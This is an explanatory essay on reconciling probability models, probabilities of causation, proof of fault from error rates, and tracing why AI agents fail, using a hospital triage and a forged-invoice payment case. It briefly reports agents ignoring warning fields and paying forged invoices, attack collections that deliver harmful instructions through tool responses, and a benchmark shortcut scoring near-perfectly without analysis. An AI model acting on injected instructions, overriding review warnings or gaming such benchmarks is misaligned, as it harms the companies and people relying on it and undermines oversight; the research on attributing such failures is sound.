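*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) shows that two equally accurate models that disagree about many people can always be improved. The paper's algorithm, Reconcile, uses the disagreement to identify which model is wrong and where.

Suppose a patient died after the hospital's model A gave her a 15% probability of needing the emergency department. An expert for the family proposes model B, which gives her 45%. The two sides could proceed as follows.

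1. They agree on what counts as a disagreement, say a gap of more than 20 percentage points, and on the share of patients they will tolerate in dispute, say 3%.
2. They take 10,000 patients whose right level physicians have established and whose records neither side used in training. They find 1,000 patients on whom the models disagree.
3. They split these patients into those for whom A's prediction is lower than B's and those for whom it is higher.
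4. In each group, they compare each model's average prediction with the share of patients who really needed the emergency department.
5. They correct the model with the worst mismatch, giving larger groups more weight, by shifting its predictions for that whole group by the size of the error.
6. They repeat this until the models disagree on fewer than 3% of patients.

The data might look like this, if each model gives everyone in a group the same probability:

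| Group | Patients | Model A | Model B | Needed the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lower than B | 600 | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| A higher than B | 400 | 50% | 20% | 50% |

Roth and colleagues measure accuracy by squared error, also known as the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the patient needed the emergency department and 0 if she did not. If the models agree on the other 9,000 patients, their squared errors are exactly equal, so overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Each correction then improves one model by a known amount:

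reduction in squared error = share of patients in the group × (actual rate − average prediction)²

Model A's mismatch in the group of 600 is the largest. Raising its predictions there by 25 points reduces its squared error by 0.06 × 0.25² = 0.00375. The models still disagree on 400 patients, or 4%, so there is a second round. This time B's predictions are too low, and raising them by 30 points reduces its squared error by 0.04 × 0.30² = 0.0036. The two models' predictions are now within five points of each other for every patient. For the patient who died, A gives a probability of 40% and B gives 45%.

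The method works because two predictions more than 20 points apart cannot both be within 10 points of the same measured rate. A large disputed group therefore exposes an error in at least one model. Each correction reduces a squared error that cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. The amount of data needed does not depend on how complicated the models are or how much patient information they use.

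### Agreement without truth

Reconcile produces agreement about most people if both sides accept the same data, but it does not show that the agreed probability is correct for any individual. In the group of 600, 240 patients needed the emergency department. Each of the 600 may have had a 40% chance of needing it, or those 240 may have been certain to need it and the other 360 certain not to. The outcomes would look the same in either case. Roth and colleagues note that outcome data also cannot distinguish a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain from one in which God picked the rainy days at random before time began. Each correction moves a model closer to the truth, but the corrections stop once the models agree, whether or not they are right.

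Two reconciled models can also still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey, who is in the 1% on whom the models differ and gains nothing from their agreement about everyone else. They suggest referring such people to a panel of experts, or using whichever prediction is more favourable to them. A hospital can do this if there are few such patients. In triage, the more favourable prediction would usually be the more urgent one.

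Even a small remaining gap can change what happens to a patient. Predictions of 10% and 14% count as agreement in the example above, but only the second passes the hospital's 12% threshold and puts "emergency department" in the set. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) argues that disagreement matters in practice because people can take only one action, and conflicting predictions leave it unclear which is best. Du and colleagues (2024) extended Reconcile to seek agreement on the best action as well as on the probability.

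*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) reports the first practical test of Reconcile, with 4,517 runs on pairs of models that predicted outcomes such as reoffending, income and credit risk. The models in each pair had similar accuracy, but their predictions differed by more than 20 points for at least 5% of people. Reconcile finished within seven rounds every time, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256 rounds. In nearly all cases, no disagreement above the threshold remained, and accuracy generally improved.

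None of these prediction tasks was medical. When Behzad and colleagues reconciled more than two models one after another, the result also depended on the order. On the income data, one order gave a final squared error of 0.155 and another 0.146, so at least some people received different predictions under the two orders. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies pairwise reconciliation to a whole set of models, starting from their average prediction. But if the order is arbitrary, the prediction for one patient can still be partly arbitrary after every model has been corrected.

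### Is the reference class really a problem?

Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which consists of a simplified description of the situation and a rule that turns the description into a number. This applies even to dice, since calling a die fair is already a simplification. If so, conflicting numbers for one patient are no more puzzling than conflicting forecasts from two weather models. Höltgen would allow Jolie to call 87% her own risk, as long as she understood that another method could give another number.

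In his view, a method is useful when it is calibrated on the sets of cases that matter to the person using it. If a hospital gives each of 100 patients a 15% probability of needing the emergency department, about 15 of them should need it. The hospital can then work out in advance what a policy will do across many patients, without knowing which ones will need emergency care.

Suppose the hospital counts an unnecessary emergency visit as 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency as 9. If a patient's probability of having an emergency is p, the expected harm is 1 − p if she is sent in and 9p if she is kept at home. Sending her is therefore better when p is above 10%. If the predictions are calibrated at every level, no other cut-off would do less total harm.

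This gives the family an argument that does not depend on the patient's true risk. Model A gave her a 15% probability of needing the emergency department, so a policy that weighted mistakes this way would have sent her there. The agent instead recommended the most probable level of care, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. The hospital would have to defend that policy, and it could not do so by pointing out that "stay at home" was the most likely answer.

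Höltgen says that people should justify policies rather than single actions. But he admits that this is harder for a few very grave decisions, such as a choice of cancer treatment, because we can't expect predictions to be calibrated on such a small set. He thinks a good record still gives some reason to trust the next prediction, and that more caution may be sensible when the stakes are high. His argument therefore suits the hospital, which makes thousands of triage decisions, better than the patient, who could die from a single wrong one.

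His solution also leaves the choice of groups open. The hospital may want calibration across all its patients, while the family cares about women of her age with her complaint. Someone has to decide which groups matter, so the reference class problem returns as a question about whose interests the method should serve. Dawid, who also rejects objective individual risks, proposes a practical solution that limits forecasters to a few characteristics, which a law could specify. A person could still appeal on the ground that the forecast left out something relevant about him, but he would have to make the case.

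### Justifying a decision without an agreed probability

These views lead to different arguments for someone who must defend one decision. On Dawid's view, the hospital can report the rate among patients who share her recorded characteristics and explain why it chose those characteristics, but it should not call that rate her true risk. With Reconcile, the family's expert can challenge the hospital's model only if the expert's own model disagrees with it about many patients. If the models disagree only about her, they can be tested on only one outcome, which cannot show that 15% was wrong. On Höltgen's account, the two sides would argue about the policy rather than her case.

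Sometimes the choice between probabilities doesn't affect the decision. The patient's probability of needing the emergency department was 15%, 40% or 45%, depending on the model, and all three are above the 10% cut-off. If one model had given 8% and another 14%, the decision would have depended on which model was used, and the hospital would have needed a rule for such cases, for example asking a clinician.

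The payment can be judged in the same way. Suppose a phone call to the supplier costs $20 and would reliably expose a forged invoice. For a payment of $48,000, the call is worth making if the chance of fraud is above 20/48,000, or about 1 in 2,400. Whichever reference class the company chooses, its tests cannot show that the agent's error rate is below that level, so they do not justify skipping the call. The results for all 3,000 test payments, the most favourable class, are consistent with an error rate as high as 1 in 1,000, and the results for payments to new accounts are consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 20.

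## Whether the decision caused the harm

The agent's advice may not have caused the patient's death, because she might have died even in the emergency department. Causation is simpler in the payment case because the agent transferred the money. If a clerk had later paid the same forged invoice, that would have been a separate decision.

The cause of the decision itself is also hard to establish, both for the payment and for the triage advice, because it depends on how the agent would have behaved if something had been different. The agent could have decided as it did because of the wording of the invoice, a gap in its instructions, an earlier mistake in the run, or chance.

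### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity (PN) as the probability that the harm would not have happened without the decision, given that both happened. Let x stand for sending the patient home, x′ for admitting her, and y for her death. Then

PN = P(no death under x′ | x and y)

In a civil case, the family usually has to show that the advice more likely than not caused the death, which means a PN above 50%.

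Suppose that 4% of comparable patients die if they are sent home and 2.5% die if they are admitted. Whether admission would probably have saved her depends on how many of the patients who die at home would have lived in hospital. Her family cannot conclude from the 97.5% survival rate among admitted patients that she would almost certainly have survived too. Most of those patients would also have survived at home, and her death there suggests that she was sicker than most.

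Tian and Pearl derive limits on this share under exogeneity, which means that the patients sent home and the patients admitted do not differ in ways that affect their survival, as if a coin had decided who went where:

max(0, P(y|x) − P(y|x′)) / P(y|x) ≤ PN ≤ min(P(y|x), 1 − P(y|x′)) / P(y|x)

With the hospital's figures, the lower limit is (0.04 − 0.025) / 0.04 = 37.5% and the upper limit is 0.04 / 0.04 = 100%. The range is this wide because the same death rates can come from very different populations. Here are three ways in which 10,000 patients could produce them:

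| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would die either way | 250 | 200 | 0 |
| Would die only if sent home | 150 | 200 | 400 |
| Would die only if admitted | 0 | 50 | 250 |
| Deaths if all are sent home | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Deaths if all are admitted | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Probability of necessity | 37.5% | 50% | 100% |

In population A, admission would have saved 150 of the 400 patients who die at home. In population C, it would have saved all 400 but killed 250 others. The death rates are consistent with both populations, but the family would lose in A and win in C.

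### The assumption that admission never kills

Population A is the right one if no patient who would survive at home would die in hospital. This is an assumption of monotonicity, which means that a change in one direction, here from home to hospital, never makes the outcome worse for anyone. If exogeneity also holds, PN has a single value:

PN = 1 − 1/RR

RR is the relative risk, the death rate at home divided by the death rate in hospital. Here it is 4 / 2.5 = 1.6, so PN is 37.5% and the family falls short of the civil standard. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2, which guarantees a PN above 50%, and they call that requirement a conservative reading of "more probable than not". A relative risk of 1.6 defeats the family's claim only if monotonicity holds.

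Oddly, this means the hospital's best defence is that admission never harms anyone, while the family's case is stronger if hospitals are dangerous. PN exceeds 50% if more than 50 in 10,000 patients would die only if admitted, for instance from an infection caught on the ward.

Nobody can count these patients directly. Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021) explain in *Causes of Effects* that even an experiment on patients with very similar characteristics cannot do so, because it cannot test both options on the same person. A perfect trial with millions of patients would give the same 4% and 2.5% for A, B and C.

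Data can sometimes refute monotonicity, though. If it holds, the death rate in ordinary practice, where doctors choose whom to admit, must lie between the rate with everyone admitted and the rate with everyone sent home. A rate of 2% would be below both, which would mean that some patients who survived at home would have died in hospital. A rate of 3% would be compatible with all three populations, so it would prove nothing. Even proof that admission kills some patients would not show whether it would have saved this patient.

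The calculation so far also compares being in the emergency department with being elsewhere, but the agent only gave advice. Suppose 80% of patients follow advice to go to the emergency department, and they are as likely to benefit from going as those who don't follow it. Under monotonicity, the probability that the agent's advice was necessary for the death is then 0.8 × 37.5% = 30%.

### What more data can add

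A trial could also record patients' characteristics, such as whether they have chest pain. Suppose half of the 10,000 comparable patients do. Among these 5,000 patients, 350 would die if sent home and 100 if admitted. Among the others, 50 would die if sent home and 150 if admitted. The totals are still 400 and 250, but admission must save at least 250 of the 350 patients with chest pain who would die if sent home. If the patient who died had chest pain, PN is therefore at least 71%. If she did not, it could be anything from 0 to 100%. If nobody recorded whether she had chest pain, PN is at least 250/400, or 62.5%, so the family would meet the civil standard because of trial data about other people.

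Mueller and colleagues report a similar effect for a related quantity, the probability that a vaccine would save a person who would otherwise die. In their invented example, this probability is between 10% and 50% for the whole population, between 55% and 75% for people of one ancestry, and between 0% and 25% for people of the other. The range for the first ancestry is entirely above the range for the whole population. So the reference class problem applies to probabilities of causation as well as to error rates.

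Hospital records violate exogeneity because doctors tend to admit the sicker patients, and Tian and Pearl show that such records alone place no limit on PN. Combining records with a trial can be far more informative. They imagine a lawsuit over a drug. In the trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it. The trial alone seems to favour the manufacturer, since assuming monotonicity gives a PN of only 12.5%. Outside the trial, half of all patients choose the drug, and 2 in 1,000 of them die, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who do not.

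According to the trial, 28 of these 2,000 people would die without the drug, and the 28 deaths among the non-users account for all of them. So none of the users would have died without the drug, which means it killed both users who died. PN is therefore 100%, even without assuming monotonicity. Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to make the point, and real data would rarely be so clear. For triage, there would often be no trial, because few ethics committees would let researchers randomly send home patients who might have an emergency.

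These formulas cover two options and two outcomes, but a triage agent chooses among four urgency levels, and a patient can recover, become disabled or die. In *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, Shu and Li (2026) prove exact formulas for any finite number of options and outcomes. With n values, the older method needed a computer to solve for n^n × n unknowns, which is 1,024 when n is four and 100 billion when n is ten. Their limits are sharp, so every value within the range is consistent with the data. If the range still includes 50%, only more data or stronger assumptions can narrow it.

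*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) presents a method for using incomplete causal knowledge. A hospital might have one study of how age affects survival and another of how blood pressure does, but none that measured both. The method can combine the two studies, and can also use information about intermediate steps between treatment and outcome. It generally gives a narrower range for the probability of causation, rather than a single number.

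### Loss of chance

Some courts respond to this uncertainty by changing what counts as the harm. Under the loss-of-chance doctrine, a patient or her family can claim for the lost chance of a better outcome without showing that proper care would probably have produced that outcome.

In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), Washington State's Supreme Court allowed a claim over a late cancer diagnosis that had cut a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died anyway, so his family would have recovered nothing under the ordinary standard. Courts disagree about such claims. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), Britain's House of Lords rejected one by a man whose chance of a cure had fallen from 42% to 25% after a doctor misjudged a lump.

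The size of an award depends on how a court measures the chance. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court of Massachusetts subtracted the patient's chance after the negligence from the chance before it, and awarded that share of full damages. For the triage patient, the difference is 97.5% − 96% = 1.5 percentage points, so if full damages were $1 million, her family would receive $15,000. A court could instead use the probability that admission would have saved a patient who died at home. Under monotonicity, that probability is 37.5%, and the award would be $375,000. The second award is larger because it takes her death into account, while the first is based only on her chances before the outcome was known.

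Subtracting one chance of survival from the other suits patients who were already likely to die, such as Herskovits. If a patient died despite an excellent chance under either decision, as is typical of a rare triage error, the family would receive very little. In either case, the family would still have to prove fault.

### What made the agent decide as it did

The error behind a bad payment can occur well before the transfer. *TRACE* (2026), a study of how to trace an agent's failures to the material it was given, includes a test case in which an agent reads an outdated instruction file. The file sets the limit for the standard invoice route at $50,000, although the current limit is $25,000. The agent sends a $45,000 invoice to ordinary accounts payable instead of procurement, ignoring two fields that mark the invoice as needing procurement review and its approval as pending. An investigator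 could blame the file, the agent's disregard of the two warnings, or whoever failed to update the file.

Reading an agent's trace can suggest why it failed, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that it cannot separate a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. In one collection of attacks on agents, responses from outside services carried the harmful instructions in 84.9% of the successful attacks. This high share does not show that the channel is especially dangerous, because the collection's designers had used it in 84.6% of the labelled tasks. After adjustment for the kind of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference between the channels.

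Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose restoring the agent to a moment before the failure, changing only the suspected cause, and letting it continue. In the payment case, the company could delete the invoice's line about a new bank account, or keep the line word for word but present it as coming from a different source. Changing the source can have a large effect. In an experiment they cite by Chen and colleagues, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a wrong claim when the same words appeared under another role, such as a user's message instead of the model's own reasoning.

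### Why a second run may not repeat the first

All of this requires the company to recreate the original run, but an agent given the same invoice twice may pay it the first time and question it the second. The most familiar reason is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually draws one at random.

Turning sampling off, so that the software always takes the most probable token, does not fully solve the problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested this setting on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and found that outputs still varied. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions can slightly change the total. If two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can determine which is chosen,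 and one different token can change everything after it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds that commercial services process many customers' requests together, so the result for one customer can depend on how busy the service is.

Calculating with 32-bit numbers makes the variation almost negligible, but it is slower than using the shorter formats that providers prefer. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) tests a faster way to reduce the differences in output between number formats. The method adds less than 4% to the response time for small batches and brings the outputs closer together, but does not guarantee that they match.

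The world outside the model also changes. By the time of an investigation, the bank balance will be different, the supplier's record may carry a fraud warning, and the provider may have withdrawn the model.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that even a saved copy of the whole environment can be incomplete. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, with a fixed script in place of a language model. They then restored each state five times with the same random seed, the number that starts a computer's sequence of random draws. The five copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

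The saved copy did not include the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that position too, all 24 states matched the original. So if a company replays a payment five times and gets the same result each time, that does not show it has recreated what happened. Comparing only final results would not have revealed the problem, because the tasks ended the same way in every condition.

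If the company can't replay the run exactly, it can still repeat it many times. If the agent pays the forged invoice in 190 of 200 runs, it has a systematic weakness, but if it pays in only 3, the original payment was a rare error. Repeating the runs without the line about the new account would show how much that line raises the rate. This would help the company repair the agent, but a difference in rates doesn't establish whether the line caused the original payment.

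### Replaying a run with its original randomness

To answer that, the company would have to change the invoice and keep the luck. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how this could work. The model gives each possible token v a score. The sampler adds a separate random number U(v) to each score, drawn from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and picks the highest total:

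next token = the v with the largest score(v) + U(v)

This selects each token with the probability that the model gave it. The numbers U are now the only source of randomness, so the output depends only on the prompt, the model and U. If the sampler stores U, an investigator can change the prompt while holding the model and U fixed.

Suppose the agent chose between two tokens, "pay" with a probability of 60% and "ask" with 40%, and it paid. The investigator adds a warning that the account is new, which lowers the probability of "pay" to 30%. A fresh run would pay 30% of the time, while a replay with the stored random numbers shows definitively whether the agent would have paid despite the warning or asked. If the change had raised "pay" to 70% instead, the replay would always pay, because a change that favours the original choice cannot reverse it.

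Few companies will have stored these numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) presents a way to infer them from the text the model produced. The text rules out many values but does not determine the numbers completely. In the example, 60 of every 100 equally likely draws lead to "pay" without the warning, and 30 of those 60 also lead to "pay" with it. Since the agent paid, the chance that it would have asked if it had seen the warning is 50%. This is another probability of necessity, this time for the missing warning as a cause of the payment.

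The 50% holds only if the agent's sampler worked this way. Other samplers can produce the same probabilities for each token and still give different results when the prompt changes. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) also notes that this kind of replay always makes the observed token more likely than a fresh run would (here, 50% against 30%). This biases the replay toward the original wording, but the company cares about the action, which an agent can announce in many different words.

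Stored randomness also helps less as the replay diverges from the original. If the agent in the replay asks a person about the new account, the investigator has to supply the answer, because nobody gave one at the time. Similarly, if the agent had told a patient to go to hospital, the patient might have asked a question that is not in the record.

### Automated failure attribution

Developers of agents need explanations for thousands of failures, so researchers have tried to find the causes automatically. The usual task is to read the transcript of a failed run and identify the agent responsible and the mistake step, which *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Identifying the agent is easier because one agent may take many steps.

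The Who&When benchmark began this line of work in 2025 with failed runs of systems of cooperating agents. The best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for identifying the step responsible was right in only 14.2%. *AgenTracer* later reported that reasoning models' accuracy was generally below 10%, and introduced a small specialised model that beat large commercial ones by up to 18.18%.

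People wrote the labels in *Who&When*, and a failure often has more than one defensible label. Suppose the payment agent read the invoice without checking the account number, noted that the invoice was in order, and then sent the money. Correcting any of these steps might have saved the $48,000. *Who&When Pro* avoids this judgement by creating failures with a known cause. It replays the first part of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* kept only the errors that turned success into failure. The result is 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks.

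However, inserting an error can leave traces that reveal its location. In one subset of *Who&When Pro*, the agent's written reasoning stops after the faulty step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that choosing the last step with any reasoning locates the error 99.7% of the time, so a model could score almost perfectly on that subset without analyzing the failure.

Simple rules also do well on natural failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested an older model, GPT-4o, on 39 failed runs of airline tasks, in which the labelled step usually came near the end. In the 32 runs with at least six steps, the model chose one of the first two steps 18 times and the labelled step only 6 times. Always naming the last step did better. Part of the gap arose because the model looked for the origin of the problem, while the label marked the point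 where the agent gave up. When the researchers explained this convention to another model, its accuracy roughly doubled but was still lower than the rule's.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use no labels and instead test whether a diagnosis works. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails. They test each diagnosis as follows.

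1. A model reads the whole record of a failed run, then names one step and one action to replace what the agent did there.
2. The software restores the shop to its state before that step and checks that every recorded result reappears exactly.
3. It carries out the replacement action, and the original agent continues from there five times.
4. It does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo.
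5. The score, called causal repair, is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo.

The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover without help. When the researchers replayed an agent's own action at a random step, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time.

They tested 13 recent models on 62 failures. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36.1, though the Claude models ran below their highest effort setting. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that one model is better than another. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

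One of these failures shows how much can depend on a single step. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email to him was missing or incomplete. Seven models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with once with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the better models overall, changed a refund at step 42. The agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded three times out of five with the original refund.

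Agreement with other models is a poor substitute for this test. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step on 87% of the failures and would have ranked first on agreement, but it ranked eighth on repair. A successful repair also may not identify the earliest cause. A phone call to the supplier just before the transfer would have saved the company's money even if the real problem was an instruction file written months earlier.

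For a single decision, the variation between diagnoses matters more than the average score. When Canale and Soulis ran GPT-6 Luna a second time on the same failures, its average score fell only from 37.1 to 33.5 points. But it chose the same step in only 74% of cases, and its score on a given failure changed by 21 points on average. They had excluded failures that the agent did not repeat in at least one of two further attempts, and those from which it often recovered when restarted. A payment agent's error would therefore have been excluded if the agent handled the same invoice correctly in both further attempts.

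## Whether error rates can prove fault in one case

Once the $48,000 is gone, the parties may use the agent's error rate to argue about fault in this one decision. The developer could point to the 3,000 clean test runs as proof that the agent was careful. If the agent had a bad record, the company could argue that this payment was careless too.

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, reject such arguments. They hold that measurements of a system's overall performance can justify or implicate the system, but cannot assign blame or innocence for a particular decision. They say that this follows from the nature of such evidence and do not argue for it further. Spelled out, the argument could run like this:

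1. The same error rate is compatible with this decision having been sound and with its having been faulty.
2. A finding that the decision was faulty, or that it was not, requires individualised evidence, which is evidence connected with this event itself, as opposed to a rate for events of its kind.
3. An error rate is not individualised evidence.

If all three premises are true, an error rate alone can neither convict a decision nor clear it.

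### A rate fits sound and faulty decisions alike

A decision is faulty if it fell short of the standard that applied to it, for instance because the agent skipped a required check. An agent that makes every required check but is fooled by a perfect forgery has made a wrong payment without fault. If it skips a check, it is at fault even when the supplier turns out to be genuine and the payment is right. Error rates usually count wrong outcomes, so they measure fault only indirectly.

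Suppose the agent's true error rate is 0.1%, or 1,000 wrong payments in a million. An auditor who knows only that the agent made a payment should conclude that it was almost certainly right. But the company already knows that the $48,000 payment was wrong, and wants to know whether it was also faulty, for example because the agent skipped a check. The rate would be 0.1% whether the agent skipped a check in all 1,000 cases or in none, so it does not prove that this payment was faulty. It does not excuse the payment either, just as a driver's thirty years without an accident do not show that he stopped at a red light this morning.

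A rate can show what the agent did in a single payment only if it is 0% or 100% and covers every payment, including that one. For example, if the agent has never checked an account number, it did not check the number for this payment. Test runs cannot give such a rate for a later payment because they do not include it.

However, the fact that evidence is compatible with both possibilities is a weak reason to reject it. Courts rely on witness statements, which are also compatible with the defendant's innocence because witnesses can be mistaken. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that a verdict needs individualised evidence.

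### The proof paradox

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a driver, Mrs Smith, who breaks both legs when she swerves to avoid a taxi weaving across the road. She saw that it was a taxi but could not see its colour. Red Cab operated six out of ten taxis in town that night, and Green Cab operated the rest, so the probability that one of Red Cab's taxis caused the accident is 60%. A civil court requires only that a claim be more probable than not, yet most people feel uneasy about making Red Cab pay. The proof paradox is that the evidence reaches the required probability but still seems insufficient for a verdict.

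The unease remains even when the probability is higher. In Thomson's second case, Tice and Simonson each want a man called Summers dead, and both fire at him independently while he is out hunting. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five. A single pellet kills Summers, and nobody can tell whose it was. The probability that Tice killed him is 95%, and Thomson cites a survey in which more than two thirds of judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 95% or less. Both men are guilty of attempted murder, but she thinks we should be just as uncomfortable about convicting Tice of murder.

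AI agents could produce the same problem. Suppose the company used payment agents from two vendors and kept no record of which agent handled which invoice. If one vendor's agent made 60% of the payments that day, the company's case against that vendor would be as strong as Mrs Smith's against Red Cab.

### What bare statistics lack

Thomson's explanation is that the share of taxis has no suitable causal connection with the accident. She describes three kinds that would be suitable. The accident could have caused the evidence, as when a witness reports that the taxi looked red. The evidence could point to a cause of the accident, as when a party for Red Cab's drivers that evening turned into a drunken brawl. Or the evidence and the accident could share a cause. If a red taxi hit a parked car four blocks further on and its driver seemed drunk, his drunkenness would explain both crashes.

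Each kind has a counterpart in the payment case. The trace may show that the agent never looked up the supplier's old account number. An instruction file may have listed a familiar logo as sufficient proof. Or the agent may have skipped the same check on another invoice an hour later, after the same faulty software update. The 3,000 test runs are not connected to the payment in any of these ways.

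On this account, numerical evidence can still be individualised. Thomson gives the example of an employer whose workforce differs widely in racial composition from the local population. The figures are evidence that the employer intends to discriminate, and that intention would explain both the figures and the rejection of a particular applicant. An agent's failure rate could work in the same way if it were evidence of a specific defect that also helped cause the disputed payment. If the agent pays every invoice above $40,000 without checking the account, but always checks before paying a smaller one, the pattern is evidence about the $48,000 payment. An overall failure rate of 0.1% is not evidence of any such defect.

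Thomson wants individualised evidence because without it a true verdict would be true only by luck. If a jury convicts Tice because of the pellet count, it is just luck if he was the killer. She does not claim that individualised evidence makes a verdict more likely to be true, since an eyewitness can be less reliable than a market share. She compares the jury to Alfred, who knows that his friend Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery. Alfred can be 95% sure that Bert will lose, but he does not know it. If he tells Bert "I know you are going to lose" and Bert throws the tickets away, Bert can complain even if none of them would have won, because Alfred invited him to rely on something he could not guarantee. A jury's verdict also leads others to act, since the defendant pays or goes to prison because of it.

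*Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* (Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl, 2023) describes a different test, sensitivity, which Enoch, Spectre and Fisher proposed in 2012. Evidence for a claim is sensitive if it would have been absent had the claim been false. If a Green Cab taxi had caused the accident, Red Cab would still have operated 60% of the taxis, so the market share fails the test. A witness who reported a red taxi would probably not have done so if the taxi had been green. Similarly, the company's test record would be the same whether or not the agent checked the account before this payment, but a complete trace would differ.

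Enoch and his co-authors think courts should care about sensitivity because of incentives, not for its own sake. If a court held people liable because of what others like them usually do, nobody could avoid liability by behaving well. Likewise, a vendor whose liability for each payment depended only on its agent's average error rate would gain nothing from taking extra care over any one payment.

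The philosopher Martin Smith offers a third account. He calls support for a claim "normic" if the claim being false despite the evidence would require a special explanation. If a reliable witness reports a red taxi and the taxi was green, there must be an explanation, such as bad lighting or a lie. But if the only evidence is that most taxis are red, a green taxi needs no special explanation, because some taxis are green.

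Schmidt and colleagues prefer this account because a judge can apply it before knowing the truth. On the other two accounts, taken at face value, a mistaken witness's testimony is not individualised, because no red taxi caused the testimony and it was not sensitive to the facts. A judge would then have to know who caused the accident to know what kind of evidence she had. Enoch and his co-authors reply by asking whether the evidence would be sensitive if the claim were true.

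Smith's account also shows how a test record differs from a hard limit. If the company's software blocks payments to accounts outside an approved list, and money still reaches such an account, a bug, a gap or tampering must explain it. But an occasional wrong payment is expected from an agent with a 0.1% error rate. An engineer would still look for a cause, but she might find only an unlucky draw, since the model draws its words at random.

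### Objections to requiring individualised evidence

Krauss, in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, accepts for the sake of argument that bare statistics lack the properties of individualised evidence, and asks why a court should care. Thomson herself says it is very hard to explain why individualised evidence makes us less reluctant to impose liability. The philosopher Sarah Moss answers that a verdict requires knowledge. In a civil case, she argues, the jury must know that the defendant is probably liable. Krauss replies that there is no legal right to be judged on the basis of knowledge. He quotes model instructions from four American federal circuits, under which civil juries decide only whether a claim is more likely true than not. Ignoring accurate evidence also hurts victims of crime and people who have suffered harm.

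Krauss adds that psychologists have repeatedly found people reluctant to assign liability based on bare statistics. One explanation is that jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine that the defendant is innocent. He points out that these experiments describe the intuition but do not justify it.

The best-known difficulty for his position is the case of the gatecrashers. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid and 501 climbed over the fence, and there are no tickets to show who did which. Each spectator is 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher. If that is enough for a civil verdict, the organisers can sue all 1,000 and win every time. At $1 a ticket, they would collect $1,000 although they are owed $501. Krauss considers several replies, including a rule that each spectator pays in proportion to the probability, or about 50 cents. That corrects the total, but the 499 who paid must still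 pay again. The rule may be an acceptable way to share a loss, but it makes no sense as a finding of fault, because each spectator either climbed the fence or did not.

Ross (2021), in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, argues that refusing to rely on statistics can itself be unjust, and draws his main examples from real cases. In Britain, workers who had breathed asbestos dust under several employers developed mesothelioma. According to a popular medical theory at the time, a single fibre could cause this cancer. Nobody could show which employer's dust was responsible, so every claim would have failed under the ordinary rules. Starting with *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* in 2002, the courts allowed workers to recover damages from any negligent employer that had materially increased the risk. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during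 pregnancy could not find out which company had made the pills that gave them cancer. California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from the manufacturers according to market share.

These rulings are strong evidence against an absolute ban on bare statistics. But Ross notes that every employer and manufacturer in them had been negligent, so the court risked only making one negligent company pay for harm that another had caused. In cases like Mrs Smith's, a defendant such as Red Cab may have done nothing wrong. Ross still rejects a categorical ban in such cases and thinks courts should weigh the reasons on each side. He imagines a route on which one company runs 9,999 of every 10,000 buses, and argues that refusing to hold it liable for an accident there would be hard to defend.

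His real cases therefore show that a rate can link a party already known to be at fault to a particular harm, but they give much less support for using a rate to prove the fault itself. The requirement of individualised evidence is easiest to defend when it applies only to proving fault.

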